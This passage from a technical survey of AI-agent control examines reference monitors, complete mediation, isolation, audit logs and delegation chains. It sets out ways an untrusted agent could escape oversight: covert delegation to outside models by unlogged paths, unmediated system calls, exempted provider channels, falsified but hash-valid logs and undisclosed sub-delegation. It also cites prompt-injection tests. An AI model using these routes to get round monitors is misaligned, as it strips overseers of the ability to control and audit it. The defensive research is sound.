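The payments repair gives a short example. The policy is that the billing code must not leave the company. Let "ask" be a single event in which the agent sends the billing module to an outside model and gets a new function back, by a path that the company neither checks nor logs. The two runs are:

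s = read, edit, test, submit

u = read, ask, edit, test, submit

Deleting "ask" from u gives P(u) = read, edit, test, submit, which is also P(s).

A monitor built like Schneider's automaton would move to the state "code read" at the first event and end the run if it received "ask" in that state. In u it never receives "ask", so it stays in that state through the edit and the test and accepts the patch.

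A stricter monitor could prevent the leak only by refusing the first event, "read", which would stop every repair. Ending the run later, at the edit, the test or the submission, would be too late in u, where the code has already left, and would stop a legitimate repair in s. In the terms of Ligatti and colleagues, no monitor can be both sound and transparent here, because transparency requires it to allow s, and the same decisions allow u.

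A more intelligent trusted model would not help, because the argument depends on what the monitor receives, not on how it decides. If events carry timestamps and "ask" causes a delay that never occurs in a safe run, P(s) and P(u) differ and the proof no longer applies, though the monitor would still have to recognise what the delay meant.

*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) makes the same point about agents that operate household devices. If an agent could cause an effect by an unobserved route, a monitor cannot use records of the normal route to tell a safe run from an undetected bypass. A long history of clean records does not help, because the monitor would have received the same records in either case.

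The argument no longer applies if the operator makes "ask" visible or makes u impossible. Anderson considered the second approach for computers that he thought no one could secure for general programming. He argued that such a computer could still run a secure query system if users could only use its query functions and could not write programs. The remaining risk was a back door in the software itself. The modern equivalent is an agent that can only read, edit and test files in a sealed environment.

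### When hidden steps do not matter

The argument requires two runs that have the same visible events but different correct verdicts. Many hidden events never produce such a pair, so an operator can ignore most of what goes on inside a computer.

Suppose the company now cares only that no patch goes into service if it charges customers on the wrong dates. Replace "submit" with "release", and let the monitor control the only route to the live server:

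s′ = read, edit, test, release

u′ = read, ask, edit, test, release

The monitor still misses "ask". But the harm would come from the patch, which has to pass the monitor before it can affect a customer. If the patch is the same in both runs, the correct verdict is also the same. If the outside model has supplied a faulty function, the fault is in the text that the monitor receives. The monitor may overlook the fault, but that would be an error of judgement, not a result of missing "ask".

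Work on industrial control systems relies on this. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) assumed that coordinated malware had infected several controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. They put a separate, protected device between each controller and the rest of the plant. The device uses an edit automaton to correct or suppress wrong commands and to issue the right ones when the controller fails to. Their mathematical model includes only sensor readings, commands to the machinery, messages between controllers and the passage of time, and leaves out internal computation. The malware can compute anything, but its commands must still go through the protected device to reach a pump. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment system with five kinds of malware.

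The guarantee holds only if the protected devices have no internet or USB access, their links to the controllers are secure, and nobody has falsified the signals at the sensors. A second cable from an infected controller to the pump would defeat the scheme, however good the automaton was.

Zhan and colleagues tested language-model agents in a simulated home. They removed instructions that had seemed unnecessary in tests where the agent always had permission, then made requests without the required permission, such as streaming a living-room camera when a resident had not consented. Four models caused forbidden effects in 265 of 432 such trials. The researchers then added a check immediately before the tool that performs the action. The check compared the requested action with the written policy and the current facts, and did not need to follow how the model had arrived at the request. Forbidden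 effects fell to zero. The result does not cover effects that could bypass the check, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge.

A check before the harmful effect is not always enough, because the correct verdict can depend on an earlier event. For example, a rule might let only some models' patches skip human review. In u′, the monitor can block the patch, but without information about "ask", it cannot determine whether the rule requires it to.

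Schneider offers a test for which earlier events matter, although he introduced it to save computing time. A system need not forward an event to the automaton if the event would not change the automaton's state. Under the rule against sending after reading, a program's first file read changes the state and its second does not. A monitor can therefore miss the second read and still make the same decisions, but if it misses the first, it will allow messages that it should have stopped. The filter that selects which events to forward must also be secure, since a program that corrupts it can get past the monitor.

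An operator who cannot make a relevant event visible can still enforce a stricter rule that does not depend on it. A monitor that misses file reads could ban all messages, and a company that cannot tell which patches had outside help could have a person review every patch. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but may forbid runs that were acceptable. In the company's case, an engineer would have to spend time on every patch, including those the agent wrote alone.

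## Guarantees and measured coverage in agent systems

In 2026 several researchers applied the reference monitor to AI agents. They typically prove that the monitor enforces its rules and assume that every effect reaches it. The proof is useful to an operator only if someone has shown that the assumption holds for the operator's system. One developer claimed complete coverage, then counted the paths in the system and had to withdraw the claim.

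### A contract for a security test

David and colleagues develop their Effect Observability Assumption using the example of a security firm whose agent looks for weaknesses in a client's websites. Banning all attacks would defeat the purpose, so the operator has to specify which ones the client has agreed to. The client's letter permits tests on all subdomains of one domain, using only GET and HEAD requests, which normally read from a site without changing it. It forbids local file operations and starting programs, limits the agent to 10,000 requests in total, and allows reports to be sent only to the operator's dashboard.

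An alignment contract expresses such a letter as conditions that a program can test. Given the events it has already allowed, the monitor allows a new one if:

- its target is in scope;
- the contract allows this kind of event;
- the contract does not also forbid it, since a ban overrides a permission;
- it would not push the running total for any resource over the limit;
- every flow of data declared for it goes to a destination that the contract permits for that type of data.

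Writing the conditions down reveals cases that the letter doesn't cover. For example, a subdomain might point to another company's server or to a private address inside the client's network. David and colleagues have the operator settle such cases in advance by using a fixed policy to convert the domain pattern into a set of approved addresses and ports.

They then follow an agent through six requests:

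1. It fetches a list of users from the client's server. The monitor allows this.
2. It sends a HEAD request to the client's login server. The monitor allows this too.
3. It asks the first server for an administration page, and the reply redirects it to a similarly named domain. The monitor allows the request, because the address the agent asked for is in scope.
4. It follows the redirect. The monitor refuses, because the new domain is out of scope.
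5. It sends a POST request to a login page on the client's server. The monitor refuses, because the contract allows only GET and HEAD.
6. It requests a page on an outsider's site and includes its findings in the address. The monitor refuses, because neither the site nor the flow of data is permitted.

Only the first three requests take place, and only those count towards the 10,000. The agent attempted the sixth because a page it had read contained hidden instructions to send its findings away. The monitor does not need to detect those instructions, since it evaluates each request regardless of why the agent made it.

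The monitor also receives less information about each request than this list shows. In the basic version of the contract, an event includes the server, port, protocol, method and size, but not the page. The events for the first and third requests therefore differ only in size and time, and a rule against administration pages would need a more detailed description of events.

### One theorem for all agents

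Let P be the list of events that an agent proposes, in order. The monitor goes through P, keeps each event that meets the five conditions, and drops the rest. Call the result Run(P). The main theorem is that Run(P) satisfies the contract for every finite list P. The proof builds up the list one event at a time:

1. The empty list satisfies the contract.
2. Suppose that the list kept so far satisfies it. If the monitor refuses the next event, the list does not change.
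3. If the monitor allows the event, then the event met all five conditions, so the longer list satisfies the contract as well.

David and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

Because P can be any list, the theorem holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if the agent is under an attacker's control, contains a back door, or only pretends to share its developers' goals. The theorem therefore fits the worst-case assumption of AI control, and the operator needs no new proof after replacing the model.

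The proof is short because it concerns a list that the monitor itself compiled. It applies to the client's websites only if Run(P) contains everything the agent did to them. This condition is the Effect Observability Assumption. Lean can't check it because it depends on how someone built and connected the actual system.

### Tools outside mediation

Adding a new tool can break the assumption. If the tool causes an effect that bypasses the monitor, Run(P) does not include that effect. The theorem still holds for Run(P), which may look perfectly compliant, but the operator can no longer use the theorem to infer anything about the whole run. David and colleagues describe the theorem as inapplicable in this case.

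No program can perfectly vet tools before an agent uses them if the tools can run arbitrary computations. Suppose a vetting program could always determine whether a tool would ever attempt a forbidden action. Someone could then take any computation and build a tool that runs it and attempts a forbidden action only if the computation finishes. The vetting program's answer would reveal whether the computation ever finishes, which no program can determine in general. A vetting program can still catch every dangerous tool, but only by rejecting some harmless ones too.

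A monitor that works during the run avoids this problem because it only has to judge the current action. But each new tool must run in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only exit is through the monitor. For an agent that can acquire tools, the sandbox is therefore one of the theorem's conditions.

### A recount of paths

The first version of *Governed MCP* claimed that its gateway mediated 100% of 123 paths from agents to the system. The author withdrew this claim in July 2026, after a rebuilt test harness found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43.

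Agents on the gateway's operating system, Anima OS, run in a sandbox for WebAssembly, a portable program format, and can affect the system only through functions that the kernel provides. The author put the gateway in the kernel because a safety library inside the agent's own process has no more authority than the agent it is supposed to restrain. The harness counted three kinds of path:

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Read-only | No governed resource | Ungated |
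|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Ten of the 16 unmediated paths need no check, in the author's view. Five return only descriptive information, such as a list of the available tools, and five reach nothing that the gateway is supposed to protect. The other six, which store and retrieve data and send and receive messages, are real gaps. These gaps concern programs that run outside the sandbox, since code inside it cannot make system calls. The message paths matter particularly for delegation, because a program has to send a message to hand work to another. The author has scheduled the missing checks for a later version.

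The gateway therefore mediates 73% of all paths, or 88% excluding the ten that need no check. These percentages do not measure the share of an agent's activity that the gateway checks, because an agent might do nearly everything through one path. They also depend on the harness's list, which covers only direct calls into the system and excludes flaws in the kernel or in the compiler that creates the sandbox.

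The same work separates coverage from judgement unusually clearly. The gateway checks a call's format, the agent's permissions and its rate of use, searches for known attack patterns, applies a written policy, and asks a language model whether the call is dangerous. On 101 test calls that the author wrote and labelled, the gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. The gateway checked the other seven dangerous calls but let them through. With the language model's check switched off, it blocked only 10 of the 37, although its coverage was unchanged.

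The revision also reduced the claimed speed from 15 checked calls per second to about 2.8, because the earlier figure counted only one step of the language model's work. The lower speed may be enough for a single agent, but calls from several agents sharing the gateway would have to queue. The operator would then have a practical reason to exempt some calls from checking, which would lower coverage again.

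### Where to place the check

A monitor can intercept effects at several levels. A monitor close to the agent has more information about what an action means, while one further out can catch actions that the agent's tools never declared.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compares several of these levels. Khan tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that in five of them an action could take effect while the run waited for a person's approval. To fix this, Khan proposes a gate, a separate program to which every tool must submit its effects and which must release each effect before the tool proceeds. Khan makes whoever installs the gate responsible for complete mediation, and describes how completely each method achieves it.

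The simplest way is to put a wrapper around each tool, a piece of code that calls the gate before the tool runs. A wrapper has the tool's name and arguments, so in the payments repair it could distinguish a release to the live server from a release to a test server. It covers only the tools that developers remember to wrap. A program that scans the source code can find some unwrapped tools, but it misses calls that are determined only at run time and calls inside other companies' code.

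A network gateway doesn't depend on developers remembering to wrap each tool. Khan placed the tools in a Linux network namespace, a private set of network connections, where the gateway was the only reachable destination. The repaired versions of all five Python frameworks passed their full set of tests there, and an unwrapped tool could not connect to the outside. This arrangement covers all network traffic from the confined program, but not shared files, local messages between programs, or shared memory.

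The operating system can enforce the same network rule on individual calls, with kernel checks that permit connections only to the gate. It can also filter other kinds of system call. In Khan's test of three channels that do not use the network, an unwrapped tool got through all three without the filter and none with it. The filter blocks all file writes, so a tool that needs a working folder also needs a more precise rule for that folder. Kernel checks may still miss what an action means, since the kernel can't, for example, determine the method of an encrypted web request. A flaw in the kernel would undermine these checks altogether.

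The level of the check also determines how noticeable a mistake is. Suppose the payments company forgets to wrap its release tool. If wrappers are the only protection, the agent's patch goes live unchecked, and the mistake might go unnoticed. If the kernel also blocks every destination except the gate, the release fails with an error and an engineer has to find out why. Khan considers this a major advantage of enforcement below the application, because a gap in coverage becomes an ordinary fault that someone will report.

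*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) moves the check outside the agent's environment. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the monitor runs on the host. The microVM has three channels to the outside: a working folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and gets the answer. Tool calls and agent-written scripts both reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so coverage does not depend on a list of tools.

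The design gives three guarantees, whatever the agent does:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

To delay a decision, the monitor applies file changes to a copy and holds outgoing requests. Meanwhile, the agent keeps working with the copy and placeholder replies. When the agent needs a real reply, such as a web page, the monitor has to decide before sending the request.

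These guarantees still depend on the assumption that the three channels are the only ones, but an operator can examine three channels more easily than a growing collection of tools. Hempel and colleagues also assume that the host and the monitor work correctly, and they do not address escapes from the virtual machine or covert channels.

They make an exception for the company that provides the agent's model. The monitor decrypts and logs traffic between the agent and the provider but always releases it, because they assume the provider is not helping an attacker. In Khoury and Hallé's terms, the agent's messages to the provider are merely observable. An operator who runs the model inside the virtual machine can drop the exception. But for a company that rents a model, the exception covers a large part of the agent's communication with the outside world.

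A monitor at the boundary also receives only a path or a destination and some data, without the tool's name or the role of each argument, so it can support fewer rules. It does not record temporary files and processes inside the machine, which Hempel and colleagues count as part of the agent. Their design can support the effect claim, but the record claim would need further logging inside the machine.

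The best-known figures for the design do not measure its coverage. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases with the design and 47.0% without protection, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The benchmark simulates its tools in memory, so no real effect crossed a boundary, and an adapter passed each tool call to the monitor instead. On the actual virtual machine, Hempel and colleagues measured only the delay, which was about 1.9 milliseconds for a file operation and 1.2 for a network request.

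The threat in the benchmark is also milder than the one in AI control. The monitor releases effects on the assumption that the agent may follow planted instructions but does not deliberately disguise where its data came from. Hempel and colleagues claim only the three guarantees above for a fully adversarial agent. An operator with an untrusted model can therefore rely on the confinement, if its assumptions hold, but not on the 2.7% figure.

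| Placement | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Tool wrapper | Calls to wrapped tools, with names and arguments | Tools without a wrapper, and scripts that the agent writes and runs |
| Network gateway | All network traffic from the confined program | Shared files, local messages and shared memory |
| Operating system | The connections, file operations and other system calls that its rules include | Calls its rules omit, the meaning of encrypted requests, and kernel flaws |
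| Isolation layer | Every effect on the channels out of the environment | Work inside the environment, tool names, and any channel the operator exempts |

An operator can combine these levels. In the payments repair, a wrapper could require a patch to pass its tests before release, while the isolation layer blocks every other route to the live server. Hempel and colleagues likewise regard checks on tools as a complement to their own design, because such checks interpret each call more fully but cover less.

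### Why isolation is a separate requirement

Even if a gate checks every request it receives correctly, its guarantee can fail if the agent can act without going through it. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose agents must attach a proof to each tool call, therefore list isolation separately from the soundness of the proof checker and the correct execution of approved calls. Their system, the Airlock, checks proofs about its own records, and isolation helps keep those records accurate.

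In their main example, an agent arranges a trip with a budget of 2,000 euros. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to issue a payment, it writes the spending limit in a ledger. For each payment j, let aⱼ be the amount charged, uⱼ the limit that the provider has issued, and rⱼ the amount in the ledger. If the provider respects its limits, then

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, so the agent only has to prove that each new booking keeps the ledger within 2,000 euros.

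Now suppose the ledger contains 900 euros, all of which the provider has charged, and the agent spends another 1,500 through its own access to the account. The charges come to 2,400 euros, but the ledger still shows 900. The agent can still give a valid proof that a further booking for 200 euros fits the budget. The checker makes no mistake in accepting it, but the proof relies on a ledger that no longer matches the account.

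Requiring each proof to cover everything the agent could do while a call runs would not solve this. If the agent could add entries to the ledger itself, those possibilities would include exceeding the budget, so no proof could succeed and the Airlock would refuse every call. If the agent instead changes the account without changing the ledger, allowing for more possible changes to the ledger does not help.

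Ciliberto and colleagues instead restrict the agent. Their isolation assumption is that the agent can affect the protected system only through the calls that the Airlock runs. The agent can influence a running tool only through the input fixed at the start.

Under this assumption, whatever can happen during a call with an agent present can also happen with none of the agent's processes running. The proof removes the agent's steps from the run one by one. Each step leaves the outside world, the records and the running tool unchanged, so the rest of the run can proceed without it. Developers can therefore analyse a tool once, with no agent present, and apply the result to every agent.

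The usual way to achieve isolation is a container or small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files or credentials, and no network route except perhaps one to the model's provider. Hempel and colleagues make the same exception. If the contract permits this route, the operator has to account for what can happen through it.

Complete isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent can keep direct access to a service if the proofs cover everything it could do there and none of it could break the contract. Isolation does not constrain other parties. If the payment provider lets a merchant charge more than the limit, the budget guarantee fails however well the operator has confined the agent.

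### What a conditional proof tells an operator

A proof that depends on coverage helps an operator narrow down what went wrong. Suppose the security firm finds traffic to an unapproved server in a separate network log. This traffic could not have occurred if the theorem of David and colleagues applied, so the firm can look for a faulty monitor, an effect that never reached the monitor, a wrongly described event, or an error in the list of approved addresses, without having to work out what the model was trying to do.

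The proof does not give the probability that its assumptions hold. Partial coverage also gives no proportional guarantee, so mediating 43 of 59 paths does not make an agent 73% safe. The operator can instead make a narrower claim about the parts of the system where coverage is complete, as *Governed MCP* does for registered tools and for the functions available to sandboxed agents. Even this claim needs care because, as in the travel budget example, an effect outside those parts can change records that the checks inside them rely on.

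Verifying the monitor is still worthwhile. Khan used a program to explore about 75 million states of a mathematical model of the gate, then ran 12 million random operations on both the model and the real software and found no difference. This work exposed faults, including one in which the gate could record the same effect as both released and rejected. But a company could install the corrected gate and forget to connect a tool to it, and only tests of the company's own installation could reveal that mistake.

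The proof also concerns effects alone, so an operator needs separate evidence for the record, source and resource claims.

Finally, coverage can change after it is established. David and colleagues prove that a system remains within its contract through any number of changes, such as new tools, replacement models and sub-agents, if mediation is in place at the start and every change preserves it. An operator who approves each new tool can check that it preserves mediation before approving it. An agent that starts its own sub-agents changes the system during the run, so the software that starts each one has to place it behind the monitor automatically.

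## Delegation and why ordinary records lose track of it

Software can put a new sub-agent under monitoring only if the agent starts it through that software. An agent might instead hand work to a model that the operator never connected to its systems, and the operator's logs could then look the same as if the agent had worked alone. Even when a handover passes through the operator's systems, ordinary logs list the actions without showing who handed what to whom.

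### What makes delegation covert

Handing over part of a task counts as delegation even if the recipient never agrees to do it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises an analysis by Castelfranchi and Falcone, in which delegation ranges from merely relying on another agent to agreeing with that agent that it will take on the task. The handover is what matters for monitoring. If the agent in the payments repair sends the billing module to an outside model, the code has left the company whether or not that model accepts the task.

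A delegated request may not include the purpose of the job. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent passes on its whole task unchanged, from partial delegation, in which it passes on a part or a reworded version. In partial delegation, the recipient gets only that instruction, without the original task or the first agent's reasoning. A request for "a function that returns the last day of a month" does not show that the code is for a payments service. Even if the company could obtain the log from the recipient's provider, it might contain nothing that connects the request to the repair.

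Delegation is covert if the agent does not disclose it and the monitor's record does not show it. People often confuse these two conditions with each other and with whether the operator had forbidden the delegation.

| Disclosed? | Recorded? | Covert? | Example from the payments repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent starts a sub-agent with the company's tool and mentions it in the summary |
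| Yes | No | No | The summary mentions an outside model, but no log contains the request |
| No | Yes | No | The summary leaves out the sub-agent, but the log contains its session |
| No | No | Yes | The agent asks an outside model by an unlogged path and submits the function as its own work |

Each of the four rows has a permitted and a forbidden version, so two of the eight combinations are covert. A rule against delegation doesn't change what the monitor receives. If the company never wrote a rule about outside models, the agent in the last row hasn't broken one, but the monitor lacks the same information as it would if delegation were banned. If an agent breaks a ban but reports it, the monitor can at least hold the patch back.

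Delegation can cause problems even when it is not covert. In the table's second row, the monitor can see that an outside model helped, but not what the agent sent to it. The definition of covert delegation applies at the time the monitor has to decide, so delegation still counts as covert if the agent mentions its helper only after the patch has gone live.

The definition does not require intent, because records can lose a handover without anyone intending it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined an unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Mainly for this reason, the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls that the model had made.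 SWE-agent had rejected those calls, so the gaps hid no completed actions. But a similar fault in software that did carry out the calls would hide a request to another model as well as deliberate concealment would.

Intent matters for estimating how often covert delegation will coincide with harm, since an agent working against its operators can choose when to use an unlogged path. But an operator cannot read intent from a log, so a definition that depended on it would be hard to apply.

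### Six events and two explanations

Mishra and Sharad proved that even when a log records every event, it may be impossible to tell from the log which events belong together. They use "delegation" to mean the authority a user gives an agent to carry out a task. To avoid confusion, this authority can be called a mandate. When the agent hands part of the task to a sub-agent, it creates a child mandate, which they call re-delegation.

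The model has three parts. The event set E contains every logged event, with details such as the actor, action, resource, result and time. The causal graph links events in E when one led to another. Tracing software usually supplies these links by passing a label, the trace identifier, from each request to the calls it causes. The relation R contains the pair (d, e) when event e took place under mandate d. Standard logs contain the first two parts but not R.

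In their example, two users give mandates d₁ and d₂ to the same agent at about the same time. The agent works with a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a company wiki (Confluence), and the log contains six events:

| Event | Action | Trace | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a file on Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |
| e₂ | Read a Slack channel | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₃ | Read a file on Drive | A | d₁ | d₁ |
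| e₄ | Read a Confluence page | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₅ | Post a message on Slack | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₆ | Write a file on Drive | A | d₁ | d₂ |

Assignment 1 follows the traces. One user wanted a document based on files in Drive, and the other wanted a Slack post based on the chat and the wiki. In assignment 2, one user asked the agent to gather material and the other asked it to publish. (Mishra and Sharad contrast the division by trace with a division by tool, but the two coincide here because trace A contains exactly the Drive events. Separating reading from publishing gives a true alternative.)

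Suppose the Slack post contains confidential text from the wiki page. Under assignment 1, the same mandate covered reading the page and posting the message. Under assignment 2, the user who authorised the post never authorised anyone to read the page. An investigator would draw different conclusions about what went wrong under each assignment, but couldn't tell from the log which one is correct.

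The proof generalises the example:

1. Treat logging as a function that takes the events, the causal graph and the relation R, and returns only the events and the graph.
2. Take any log with at least two events and two possible mandates. Choose some of the events for d₁ and give the rest to d₂.
3. Make a different choice. This gives a different relation R′.
4. The logging function discards the relation, so it returns the same log for R and R′.
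5. Any method that works from the log alone therefore gives the same answer in both cases, and is wrong in at least one.

Six events can be assigned to two mandates in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each mandate gets at least one event, and the log is consistent with all of them.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its main assumption, that no detail of an event depends on the mandate. Real logs often contain hints about the mandate. If the first user had no access to Confluence, for instance, an investigator could rule out every assignment that puts e₄ under d₁. The result therefore means only that an investigator cannot confirm a guess from the log, not that a good guess will usually be wrong.

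Traces would be a good proxy for mandates if each mandate produced one connected trace. Mishra and Sharad simulated three kinds of work to test this. The median mandate was split into 35 unconnected pieces of the causal graph when agents read from several tools in parallel, and into 55 when agents retried failed steps. The median was 1 when several agents cooperated, which Mishra and Sharad attribute to how they set up that simulation. They designed the simulations to stress-test methods, so the figures are not estimates for a typical company.

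The same proof applies to the question of who did the work, with two workers, the agent and a helper, in place of the two mandates. If the helper acts through the agent's account, the log records the same event whichever of them edits the billing module, so the log cannot be used to test the source claim.

Covert delegation is even harder to track. The log in the six-event example is complete but hard to sort, so better labels would solve the problem. But if the agent contacts an outside model by an unlogged path, the event is missing from E and can't be labeled.

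### Four requirements and a gateway

Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for records that let an investigator find everything done under a mandate:

1. Every event carries a lasting identifier for its mandate.
2. The record keeps mandates separate from causal links, because one mandate can cover unconnected events and connected events can fall under different mandates.
3. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the record links the child mandate to its parent, so that a search for the parent also finds the child's events.
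4. Different tools describe their actions in the same few terms, such as read, write, share and invoke.

They judge that ordinary audit logs meet none of the first three requirements and only part of the fourth. Tracing software can carry a mandate identifier, but it has no rules for who may issue one or how a child inherits from a parent.

Session numbers, which look like a simpler solution, do not show which session started which. An agent that retries a step may open several sessions for one mandate, and a sub-agent on another system has its own session number. *Auditable Agents* gives an example in which agent A delegates to agent B, and B uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log contains B's request for the data but not A's instruction to B, so an auditor can identify who made the request but not who set the task.

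To meet the requirements, Mishra and Sharad place a gateway between agents and their tools. For each tool call, the gateway records the target, the operation and the result. It attaches a mandate identifier that it has issued or checked itself, tied to a logged-in user, and adds the parent mandate if there is one. It then translates the operation into the common vocabulary and writes the event to the log. The gateway treats labels supplied by the agent only as hints and overrides any that conflict with what it has established. In a small test, the gateway added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls.

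In the payments repair, an engineer could search for one identifier and find the agent's edits, the sub-agent that wrote the tests, and a second attempt the next morning. They would not find what the agent asked the sub-agent to do, because the gateway leaves out prompts and message contents. The link to a parent mandate is also an optional field in the event format, so a valid event can lack the information that would identify it as delegated work.

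### "Not delegated" and "record missing"

An empty field for a parent mandate is as ambiguous as an empty list of helpers, because the software may have lost the label. Mishra and Sharad's gateway is built to avoid part of this ambiguity by recording the mandate as unknown when a call arrives without one, instead of leaving the field blank.

*Auditable Agents* describes the same ambiguity for whole phases of a run, such as an approval or a handover. A measure of how many phases a log covers cannot distinguish a phase that did not happen from one that happened without a record. The paper treats this problem as open, but a possible remedy is for the software to write a marker at the start and end of each phase. A start marker with no end marker would reveal a gap. If the agent used a path where no software writes markers, both would be missing and the log would show no gap.

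The gateway has the same limit because it records only the calls that reach it. Mishra and Sharad leave it to the operator to force calls through the gateway. The absence of a record means that the agent did not use a tool if the operator forces all calls to that tool through the gateway, but it means very little if routing is voluntary. Their simulations assumed that the gateway covered 80% of tool calls, and the perfect reconstruction they report applies only to the events it covered. They suggest comparing the log with a list of the company's tools, since a lack of calls to a tool that the agent would normally use can be a warning, but the list would not include an outside model that nobody has declared.

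Better protection of the agent's own log does not help either. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues had a coding agent's software write false records in such a chain. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them.

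Auditors face the same limit as a monitor that cannot tell two runs apart. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that if the same records fit one possible history where a claim is true and another where it is false, an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict has to call the claim undecidable. If an agent's side writes all the records and could have left out a forbidden action, the auditor can never confirm that the agent took no such action, even if the records are signed and hash-chained.

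A single authenticated request to an undeclared helper is enough to refute the claim that the agent used none. To confirm the claim, the operator needs records from a source outside the agent's control that would have shown any such request.

A second record can reveal a gap in the first even when it doesn't explain it. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log contains three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The auditor therefore knows that a fourth email exists but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged path, the agent's log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

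Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a separate log, kept outside the agent's software, that recorded the software's traffic with the model and the programs it ran. Comparing this log with the agent's own records in both directions identified 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean ones. AI models that read the agent's records without the separate log did much worse. One of the better models flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones in a different set of runs. But few operators have a second source to compare with. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, the software that ran the agent was the only writer of the record. If a request bypasses both logs, they will also agree even though both are incomplete.

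### Chains of delegation

When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A depends on B for nearly everything it knows about C. Tomašev and colleagues give several innocent reasons for this. A may have no contract with C, and the three may use different monitoring systems or have promised each other different levels of privacy. B may also not want its client to know who its supplier is. A missing name in a delegation chain is therefore poor evidence of bad intent.

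The proposed solution is attestation, a signed statement about the work. C signs a statement about its part, and B checks that part, then sends A its own result together with the signed statements. A checks B's work directly and also checks that B has properly verified C's work. A certificate from a trusted third party can assure A that B is competent to check C's work. In a longer chain, each agent repeats these steps with the agent below it.

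As with signed logs, the signature certifies who made the statement but not that it is complete. Suppose C gave half of its work to another agent, D, and did not mention this. B checks C's statement and finds nothing wrong, and so does A when it checks B's. Every signature is valid, but D does not appear in any statement, and A has no reason to expect a signature from D.

Even declared chains can lose information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which a call has a valid login but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. This can happen when an agent in the middle of the chain discards or summarises the original task and its limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. That operator can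 do this for the agents it coordinates, which do not include D.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. If C accepts liability, A can claim compensation without learning about D. This may be enough for a business that mainly wants protection against losses. It does less for a company with an untrusted model, which has to judge the patch before release and cannot undo a leak with a payment. The scheme also depends on agents obeying the rule to stop and ask.

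### Proofs that a computation is correct

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust a signer's account of a result. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent could prove that it ran a specific program correctly on a given input, in some cases without revealing the data. The proof would verify the result but not identify who computed it.

An example is the proof system that Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, designed for calculations with rounded numbers. Let f be a fixed calculation made up of additions and multiplications, x the input and y the claimed output. The system uses two error limits, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ:

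- If |y − f(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If |y − f(x)| > Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

There is no guarantee between the two limits. The verifier uses random questions, without repeating the calculation, to reduce the claim about the output to a claim about the previous layer of the calculation. It continues backwards through the layers until it reaches a claim about the input, which it can check directly. For suitable calculations, this takes far less work than computing f(x).

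The second guarantee holds against every possible prover, however powerful, including an agent with a hundred helpers. If an outside model computes y and works out the answers to the verifier's questions, the agent can pass them on and the verifier will accept. Accepting is correct, because y is close enough to f(x). The proof does not show who did the work or how much other computing took place.

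If f is the arithmetic of a particular language model, a provider could still, in principle, use such a proof to show that this model produced a given text from a given prompt, within the limits of rounding and of what the proof system can handle. This would expose a provider that had used a different model, but it would not show where the prompt came from. The prompt might already contain a function that someone else wrote.

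Cryptographers have met a similar problem with proofs that someone knows a secret. Such a proof normally shows that the prover can use the secret, but *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues) points out that the prover may be able to do so only under certain conditions, because protected hardware holds the secret or several parties hold it jointly. Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) studied algorithms that a group can run only if at least one member knows the whole secret. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as ensuring that the prover physically stores the secret on a machine it controls. Ruling out shared or outsourced knowledge therefore takes a purpose-built design even for a single secret. A repair to a payments service is far less well defined, and an agent that knows every line of its patch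 may still have had help writing it.

### Attestation by hardware

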